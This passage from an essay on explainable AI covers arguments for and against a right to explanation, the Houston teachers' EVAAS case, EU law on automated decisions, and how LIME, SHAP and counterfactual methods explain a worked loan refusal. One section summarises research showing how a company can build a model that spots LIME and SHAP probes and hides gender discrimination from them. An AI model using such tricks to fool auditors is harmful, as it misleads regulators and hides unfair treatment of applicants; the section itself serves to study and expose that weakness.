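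Suppose the lender refuses the applicant by a secret procedure, and the refusal is correct. Lazar thinks the applicant may have no valid complaint, but the rest of the community clearly does. If the lender published its rules, its data sources and the names of those responsible, it would satisfy much of what Lazar asks without writing to the applicant. An applicant whose debt record is wrong would still need to see that record.

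Lazar's argument may not apply to a small lender with dozens of competitors, because such a lender hardly governs anyone. It is more convincing for a government agency or for a credit-rating company whose scores most lenders use.

Lazar also answers those who care more about accuracy than explanation. Like Cheon, Lazar accepts medical treatments that nobody fully understands, but only because trials can show that they work and patients generally have good reason to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. Lending differs in both respects, because the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused and its interests often conflict with theirs.

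### Whether explanation is good in itself

Vredenburgh and Lazar both value explanations for what people can do with them. In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) argues that explanations are also valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. Colaner gives three separate arguments for this, from participation, knowledge and actualization. Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues take the opposite view.

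Suppose the lender was right to refuse the applicant, regulators have already approved its methods, and the applicant will never want to borrow again. The applicant then has nothing to contest or change. If the lender still does something wrong by giving no reason, that suggests explanations matter in themselves. Many people would feel insulted, but a polite conversation with a member of staff might fix that without explaining the model. Even if Colaner is right that explanations have intrinsic value, that gives the lender little idea of what to put in its letter.

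### The Houston teachers' case

A group of Houston teachers took the demand for an explanation to federal court. In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by their students' progress. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a system called EVAAS. EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the state average, allowed for statistical error, and placed the teacher in one of five categories, from "well above" to "well below".

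Teachers could lose their jobs over these ratings. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district added low student growth to its reasons for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, but between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective left in each of three years.

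The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district in 2014. It was at least the third challenge to such a system, after suits in Tennessee and Florida (Sawchuk 2014, *Houston Teachers Sue District Over 'Value Added'*). The US Constitution forbids public bodies to deprive people of property without due process, and most of the teachers had a property interest in their jobs. Under earlier rulings, the district had to give them its reasons in enough detail for them to show any error.

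In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which admitted that it never verified the results. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. SAS would have to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's scores.

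Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston district had also given teachers general information about the method, but they could not use it to verify their own results.

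Smith found that the teachers could not check their scores because of trade secrecy and their lack of access to one another's data. The ruling mentioned that the algorithms were complex but was not based on that. Each score depended on the others, so checking one meant checking the data behind all of them. The teachers' own expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores, so publishing the code might not have been enough. Software that explained which factors had lowered a score would have been even less useful, because it could not have shown whether SAS had entered the right test results.

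The district objected that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep them, but said that a public agency must give up a policy of making such serious decisions with secret algorithms if the policy denies people minimum due process. This answers the trade-secret objection well, at least for public bodies, because the agency can stop using the product without anyone forcing the company to disclose anything.

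The opinion allowed the teachers' due process claim, which concerned contesting their scores, to continue, but the district won on everything else. Smith held that the scores could be a rational way of judging teachers even if they were a blunt one. He also rejected the claim about recourse, which was that the system was too vague for teachers to know how to get better ratings.

The two sides later settled. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

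### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives special protection to people who face a significant decision a company has made by automated means alone. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally lets them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. Legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation.

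The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), finding "a genuine right to an explanation". An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her little beyond her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good.

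The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court added that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For the invented loan, the lender could say that the applicant would have scored 70 and got the loan without the record of high debt.

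Companies cannot avoid these duties just by leaving the final decision to a client. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

Dun & Bradstreet, like SAS, argued that its methods were trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would endanger such secrets, but datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that this blanket rule is illegal under EU law. A company can still ask for protection, but it must then show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which examines it in private. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* calls this "in camera proceedings".

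The Houston teachers wanted enough information to recalculate their scores. An expert in CK's case had recommended disclosing similar information, including the formula and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for an explanation that an ordinary person can follow, which is more useful to most people but harder to check. A short, clear explanation can be false, and CK had already received information that seemed to contradict the real assessment. People in her position may therefore still need a court or regulator to compare the explanation with the company's records.

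### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own explanation duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as lenders, to interpret the outputs, but it gives no rights to loan applicants.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms their interests. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a loan officer considers the system's score before deciding, and some of these decisions would fall outside the GDPR. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

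The GDPR's duties are in force as of December 2026, but the position under the AI Act is less certain. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not propose postponing the part of the Act that contains Article 86. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the proposal would also have delayed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

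The refused applicant would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR for now. If the lender's staff wrote the formula by hand, the AI Act may not apply, because it does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

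## The argument that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Some philosophers think that demands for explanations, whether ethical or legal, put the emphasis in the wrong place. In their view, people mainly need evidence that an AI system works, and insisting on explanations may deprive them of the systems that work best.

### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that medicine has never made explanation a condition of treatment. Doctors know too little about the causes of disease to require an explanation, so they rely on trials, which can show that a treatment helps even when nobody knows why.

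Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another plausible theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, which harmed patients for no benefit.

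London applies the same reasoning to a hospital choosing between an accurate but opaque system and a less accurate one that its doctors can follow. If it picks the less accurate system, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". The argument assumes that hospitals must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, which researchers dispute.

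London wants hospitals to have more than a developer's word for a system's accuracy. Regulators would approve each system only for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers would have to test it on varied data and compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would then keep checking it while they use it.

London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that Adams discusses. The model's low risk rating for asthma patients correctly predicted what would happen under normal care. Using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been a mistake, because no one could determine that from the data. A readable model might even encourage such mistakes, since people may take a plausible association for a cause.

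London is right that doctors should use a model only for tasks it has passed tests on. But in a trial where doctors used this model to decide whom to admit, they could have discovered the problem only by sending some asthma patients home. Inspecting the model would put nobody at risk.

### Other ways to meet the same aims

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem". Krishnan thinks that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people have mistaken interpretability, which is only one possible solution, for the problem itself. Krishnan would rather we say what we want from a system and then look for the best way to get it.

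*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes how Krishnan deals with two of these aims. One is that users should be justified in believing a system's outputs. Krishnan draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A nurse can be justified in believing a thermometer's reading without knowing how the sensor works, and the same would go for a well-tested AI system. The other aim is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan says that comparing outcomes across groups is enough for this, and that developers can correct many biases without being able to explain the model.

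Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whom Buijsman also discusses, defend a stricter version of reliabilism. Suppose a program rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces and does well on a technical test. Durán and Jongsma would still call it unreliable, because experts have no grounds for thinking that the shape of a face indicates criminality. The restriction is sensible, but it brings back some of the demand for transparency, because experts need to know what the inputs are to judge their relevance.

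Comparing outcomes across groups helps a regulator more than it helps an applicant whose record lists a debt by mistake. If such errors are spread evenly across the groups, the comparison will not reveal them.

### Robbins's catch

Robbins accepts that some decisions, such as refusing a loan, require an explanation, but argues that this requirement depends on the decision and not on who or what makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Similarly, a bank doesn't need an explanation from software that flags a suspicious card payment, because the customer can confirm whether the payment was genuine.

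Robbins also mentions a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and detected cases 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks the program can do no harm, because the operator would have missed the same cases without it. But Robbins notes in a footnote that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves, in which case the program could make things worse.

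For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins argues that there is a catch:

1. A decision that could harm someone requires an explanation that gives the considerations behind it.
2. If machine learning makes such a decision, the system must be explicable so that a person can check those considerations.
3. A person can check them only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable.
4. Anyone who knows that could write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program.
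5. So wherever an explanation is required, machine learning is unnecessary.

Step 1 is plausible if an explanation can give reasons for a decision without describing the underlying mechanism. A doctor who prescribes lithium can cite the patient's diagnosis and the trial results without knowing how the drug works. If the explanation had to include the mechanism, step 1 would rule out much of ordinary medicine.

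Step 2 holds only if the model effectively makes the decision. A loan officer could use an opaque model to pick out applications that need a closer look, then decide each one on grounds the officer can state. Buijsman recommends such arrangements, in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

Step 3 is too strong, because people can often recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. In Robbins's example, the software's explanation for rejecting an applicant is that the applicant is short and lives in a mainly dark-skinned neighbourhood. Anyone could see that those reasons are unacceptable. It would be harder to judge a diagnostic system that relied on a patient's exact eye colour, because doctors would have to investigate whether that was relevant. Robbins says that once they had the answer, they could put it in an ordinary program.

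Step 4 is the weakest, because a lender can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. The lender may be sure that income and debt are relevant but not know whether high debt should lower a score by 20 points or 40, or whether people with both low income and high debt should lose another 30. Machine learning could estimate those numbers from repayment records and still produce a formula that fits on one line. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends interpretable models like this for serious decisions, as a middle way between hand-written rules and opaque networks.

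The conclusion in step 5 therefore doesn't follow for machine learning in general. But Robbins was writing mainly about deep learning, and his argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a decision's need for an explanation is a reason not to leave it to an opaque model.

### The double-standard dispute

Sceptics also ask why we should demand more explanation from software than from people, which is the objection Adams tried to answer. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer may decide within seconds, partly because of an applicant's clothes, and then give respectable reasons. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to support it. We accept the reasons these people give without asking what happened in their brains.

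Zerilli and colleagues favour a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. But they object to rules that require access to a model's inner workings, which they fear would keep useful systems out of the fields that could gain most from them. They think it should usually be enough to say how much each factor counted, or what would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested something similar in CK's case.

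Psychological evidence indicates that people do apply a double standard, and for a poor reason. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This explains the attitude, but there may be better reasons for a higher standard.

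Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that human decisions are opaque but argues that the hidden processes behind them are stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and goals developers give them. Hill's examples of the risks range from AI that destroys humanity to AI that discriminates in ways nobody has seen before. In lending, regulators know which human prejudices to look for, but they would not think to check whether a network marks people down for some odd combination of shopping habits. Loan officers probably differ from one another more than Hill allows, but their prejudices are at least familiar.

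Two other philosophers, Günther and Kasirzadeh, defended a double standard in 2022 because people design algorithms and can change them. We can't redesign a loan officer's brain, so we have less responsibility for how it works. They discuss a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people after the plane's stability software pushed its nose down. We could describe the software as though it had reasons and say it "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but that would leave out the most useful fact, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. They add that some networks rely on combinations of inputs, such as the colours of scattered pixels, that don't correspond to any reason a person could recognise.

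The crash shows that investigators must be able to examine a system's design, but few passengers would want the technical details. The kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues favour may be enough for the refused applicant, provided it is true. An auditor checking whether it is true needs the access that Günther and Kasirzadeh ask for. If the double standard still seems unfair, we could reduce it by asking more of people, for example by requiring loan officers to record their reasons when they make a decision.

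### What a good average leaves out

A test shows how often a system makes mistakes but not whether it made one in a particular case. Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications and refuses 1,000 of them. Its records are correct except that they wrongly list 100 applicants as having high debt. Under the formula, the lender refuses applicants with high debt and approves everyone else, so it wrongly refuses all 100. By its own rule, it has decided 99 per cent of applications correctly, but one in ten of its refusals is a mistake.

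An applicant who hears only that the system is 99 per cent accurate will probably assume the refusal was correct, and the test results cannot show which refusals were wrong. If the lender told everyone it refused that high debt was the reason, many of the 100 would realise what had happened, so a lender with an excellent average record can still owe this applicant a reason.

Sceptics could answer that the lender should just send applicants their records. That would work here because there are only two entries to check. If the lender held several hundred entries on each person, applicants would also need to know which ones had counted against them.

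Robbins makes a similar point about surgery. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asks why, saying that the surgeon is the best in the world doesn't answer the question. A good record is a reason to trust someone until something looks wrong, and then people want to know about that particular case.

The lender's record is also less impressive than it sounds, because 99 per cent measures only how often the lender applied its rule correctly, not whether the rule predicts repayment. To test that by the standard London sets for medicine, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the people it now refuses and see how many repaid. Such a trial would cost money, but without one, the lender cannot claim the kind of evidence that justifies prescribing lithium.

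Good results may not last either. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI matters partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work outside the setting where it was developed. Opaque systems also make mistakes that nobody thought to test for. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for a traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. In lending, a recession might cause people with high debt but a good income to stop repaying. London's answer would be to keep monitoring the system, which is sensible, but borrowers can take years to default. Someone who could read the formula might see at once that it was now too generous to these borrowers, but the lender would still need new data to work out the right number.

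### An accurate system can still lead to bad decisions

In the main argument, Buijsman accepts the sceptics' view that outcomes are what count. In risky settings, a person usually makes the final decision with help from the AI, so the quality of the decisions depends on more than the AI's accuracy.

In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman describes, Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent after seeing advice from an AI that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in 2022 among 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an AI that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate, because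 they put in less effort.

These results weaken the assumption that a more accurate system will produce better decisions. They don't show that explanations would have helped, since neither result comes from comparing people who had explanations with people who didn't. London could also reply that regulators should test the person and the system together, as in the trials London proposes.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretable systems on similar practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, and a system that clinicians don't want to use helps nobody. This gives developers a reason to build interpretable systems even if the clinicians' preference is mistaken.

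### Explaining a decision or justifying it

Babic and Cohen (2024) accept that reasons matter but doubt that explanation software can supply the right ones. They argue that current methods often fail to help people plan, to reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or to support judgements such as blame. In their view, a method should be able to do these things before anyone makes explainability a moral requirement, let alone a legal one.

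Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, divides AI outputs into those people can verify and those they can't. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so the doctor has no ethical need for an explanation. Nobody can check whether a job candidate was the best one or, in Robbins's view, whether a loan decision was right. An explanation would be valuable in these cases if we could trust it. But the patterns a network finds may have no equivalent in human language, so Robbins compares explanation software to a translator of a language nobody else can read. Robbins concludes that such software adds no ethical value and that people should avoid black-box models where they need to understand the decision.

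The comparison is a little unfair, because we can test the translator on languages we know. If explanation software gave the wrong account of the loan formula, we would have good reason not to trust its account of a network. But Robbins's worry remains, because success with a simple formula would not prove that the software worked on a complicated network.

In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Savulescu, Babic and Cohen propose justifiability as an alternative goal to explainability. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act is right. Explanation software is supposed to provide motivating reasons but provides normative ones at most. They argue that normative reasons are enough, and that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

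This works well when the question is whether a decision was right. A patient may care more about why a treatment suits them than about how the software chose it. It works less well for the loan. Suppose a neural network refuses the applicant because of where they live, and separate software then writes a letter citing low income and high debt. Those could be good reasons for a refusal, but if someone from another neighbourhood with the same income and debt got the loan, the applicant has a legitimate complaint that the letter conceals. Savulescu and colleagues could say that a system which treats such people differently isn't justifiable. But showing that it does so would require comparing many decisions, which the applicant can't do alone.

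### Where the two sides differ

The two sides largely agree about many decisions. Few people on either side would demand an explanation for a move in a board game, a payment alert the customer can dismiss, or a suspected cancer that a biopsy will soon confirm or rule out. At the other extreme, Robbins and Zerilli et al. both think people should be able to get reasons for a decision such as the refusal of a loan, although both criticize common demands for explainable AI. They disagree about whether an opaque model with explanation software can provide those reasons.

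The harder cases are serious decisions that nobody can check before acting on them. Buijsman quotes Durán and Jongsma's view that a doctor can be justified in trusting a reliable system's recommended chemotherapy dose. Whether people need to know more than how reliable the system is depends on their role. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system should ask for trial results, and even an excellent explanation would be a poor substitute. A doctor who thinks the dose is too high for one patient needs to know more, because that patient may have a condition that was rare in the trials. The patient may want to know why this treatment suits them.

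London's argument implies that if trials showed doctors did more harm than good when they overruled the system, they should follow its recommendations even when they cannot see the reasons for them. Buijsman would still want a doctor who can explain the decision to the patient. In lending, a similar result would not settle whether to follow the system without an explanation, because a particular applicant's debt record could still be wrong.

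## How technical methods explain a single decision

A lender that must explain a decision to an applicant but uses a large neural network cannot find the reasons simply by inspecting the model. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Some methods use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the output to change.

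### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply close to any one case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. LIME never looks inside the model. It works like this:

1. Describe the case by features a person can understand, such as "low income" and "high debt".
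2. Make variants of the case by switching some of those features off.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the score.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original case.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum of the features to the scores, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

If f is the model and g is the simple sum, LIME looks for the g that minimises

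Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where the first part adds up the squared errors over all the variants z. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original case and σ controls how quickly the weights fall. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply limit how many words an explanation can contain.

The refused applicant's case has only four variants, including the original. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is

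87.5 − 25 (if low income) − 35 (if high debt)

A plain sum is wrong by 7.5 points for every variant, because it cannot account for the extra 30 points that the lender deducts for the combination. It gives 62.5 to someone with a low income and no high debt, just below the pass mark of 65, so an applicant who relied on it would think that paying off the debt was not enough. In fact, an applicant who paid it off would score 70 and get the loan.

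If the weights fall so steeply that the variant with both features switched off hardly counts, the coefficients become −40 and −50. The sum is then right about the effect of switching off either feature alone, but it gives 110 to someone with neither problem, whose real score is 80. Both versions are calculated correctly, but the explanation depends on σ, which whoever runs LIME has to choose. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting these sums. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful sum, meaning one that is true to what the model did. LIME can estimate how bad the fit is.

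Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly labelled 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the test messages contained the same accidental patterns.

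### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all have the same form. Each starts from a base value and adds a number for every feature. Lundberg and Lee then listed three properties that the numbers ought to have:

- They add up to the model's actual output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
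- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

The only method of assigning the numbers that has all three properties is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP.

The calculation reveals the facts about a person one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. A fact can move the score by different amounts depending on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For feature i, the Shapley value is

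φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is a person's expected score when we know only their features in S. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

To apply this to the loan, we need to know about the other applicants. Suppose half of them have a low income, half have high debt, and the two are independent.

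| What we know about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5 |
| Low income | 45 |
| High debt | 40 |
| Low income and high debt | 20 |

If income comes first, it lowers the expected score by 12.5, and debt then lowers it by another 25. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 17.5, and income then lowers it by 20. Averaging the two orders gives

- income: (−12.5 − 20) / 2 = −16.25
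- debt: (−17.5 − 25) / 2 = −21.25

The contributions of income and debt add up to −37.5, the difference between the applicant's score of 20 and the average of 57.5. Income accounts for 43 per cent of that gap and debt for 57 per cent.

These shares depend on who else applies. If only one applicant in ten had high debt, the average score would be 71.5 and income's share would fall to 26 per cent, even with the same formula and the same applicant.

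In a real model, thirty features can form more than a billion sets, so SHAP software has to approximate. It often treats the features as independent, although incomes and debts rarely are. The software may then run the model on combinations of values that hardly any real applicant has.

### The counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change that would have produced a different result. In their example, someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got it with £45,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union described this kind of explanation in CK's case, when it suggested that a company might say how far different data would have changed the result.

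The search keeps the model fixed and varies the input. If x is the real case and y′ is the result the person wants, it looks for a nearby case x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when x′ misses the target, and the second is large when x′ is far from the real case. The software keeps raising λ until the result is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

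d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature k varies from person to person. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for less if people typically differ by tens of thousands. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Two candidate explanations for the loan decision each change one fact. Without the low income, the applicant would score 60 and the lender would still refuse. Without the high debt, the applicant would score 70 and the lender would approve. Changing both facts would give a score of 80, but changing the debt alone is enough. So the explanation is "If you had not had high debt, you would have got the loan."

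The choice of distance matters here as much as the choice of σ does in LIME. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for the changes that would give five students an average prediction. With a poorly chosen distance, the search gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. With the distance above, it left the earlier grades unchanged and changed the exam scores. It also changed the two Black students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

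The search also does not account for causal links between variables. An applicant who takes a second job to pay off a debt will probably raise their income too, but the search treats debt and income as unconnected. Wachter and colleagues accept this because an accurate causal model is very hard to build, and someone who is only checking their records for errors does not need one.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that the smallest change that would reverse a decision, as measured by a formula, may not be the easiest one for the person to make. One loan applicant might find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender can't know which. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals to choose from. This would help, but a long list would lose the simplicity that makes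 counterfactuals attractive.

### Two questions about one refusal

The methods give the refused applicant quite different information.

| Method | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all variants weighted equally | −25 | −35 |
| LIME, only the closest variants counted | −40 | −50 |
| SHAP | −16.25 | −21.25 |
| Counterfactual: result of removing this fact alone | 60, still refused | 70, approved |

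SHAP shows how much each fact contributed to the gap between the applicant's score and the average applicant's. The counterfactual shows what would have got the applicant the loan. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who mistakes one for the other could waste a lot of effort. For example, an applicant who found a better-paid job because income accounts for 43 per cent of the gap would score 60 and be refused again.

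The Shapley values don't show this, because their calculation doesn't use the pass mark. If the lender lowered the mark from 65 to 60, either change would be enough to get the loan, but the Shapley values would stay the same. Their sizes could also mislead the applicant, because removing the low income would add 40 points to the score, not 16.25.

The counterfactual has the opposite weakness, since it does not mention income. An applicant might conclude that income doesn't matter to this lender, when it lowered their score by 40 points. A regulator who wanted to know what generally lowers people's scores would learn more from attributions for many applicants than from many counterfactuals. The counterfactual is better for someone who wants to know why they were refused rather than approved, which philosophers call a contrastive question.

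### Tests of faithfulness

We can compare each explanation of the loan formula with what the formula really does. This is usually impossible for a neural network because there is no "ground-truth attribution", as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts it. Researchers have had to find indirect tests instead, and some popular methods have done badly on them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, erasing what it had learned. In a second test, they trained a classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change substantially in both tests.

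Adebayo and colleagues randomised varying amounts of a network to test whether the maps produced by explanation methods would change. Simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an ordinary edge detector can do without a network.

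*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. So failing the original test does not prove that a method is useless for every task. The original experiments still showed that people cannot judge an explanation by whether it looks right.

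Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked whether a dishonest company could control how these two methods explain its model. Both methods run the model on artificial variants of real cases, and those variants often look unlike real people. A model that can detect the difference can discriminate against real people while giving unbiased results for the variants. Slack and colleagues built such models for three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The loan model decided real applications by gender alone.

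LIME was easy to fool. It ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important one for every test case in the crime datasets, and ranked the size of the loan payments relative to income first in 91 per cent of the loan cases. SHAP was harder to fool, though the simplest version of the trick still worked in 84 to 100 per cent of cases. Models disguised to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased models on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases, compared with 100 per cent for those disguised to fool LIME.

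Work on defences continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). Still, a regulator who relied on a lender's own LIME explanations could approve the lender even if it judged people entirely by gender. Comparing the approval rates of men and women would expose the discrimination, which supports Krishnan's view that it is better to look for discrimination in outcomes.

### What attributions cannot tell us

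Slack and colleagues studied dishonest companies, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can mislead even when everyone is honest. Their main theorem covers any method that is both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions, each feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a widely used method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

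Suppose a user wants to find out from the attributions whether a small increase in some feature would raise the model's output or lower it. The user can apply any rule they like, such as "a positive number means raise". Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting an effect that is there, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that the effect is absent, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

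specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing at random, without looking at the model, would work just as well. The theorem applies when the model could be almost any moderately flexible function, as a neural network could, but not to simple linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only on how much debt they have. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant with a value of −10 knows that they scored ten points below average, but not whether paying off £500 would help. That depends on how the model scores people with slightly less debt, while the average also includes people with very different debts.

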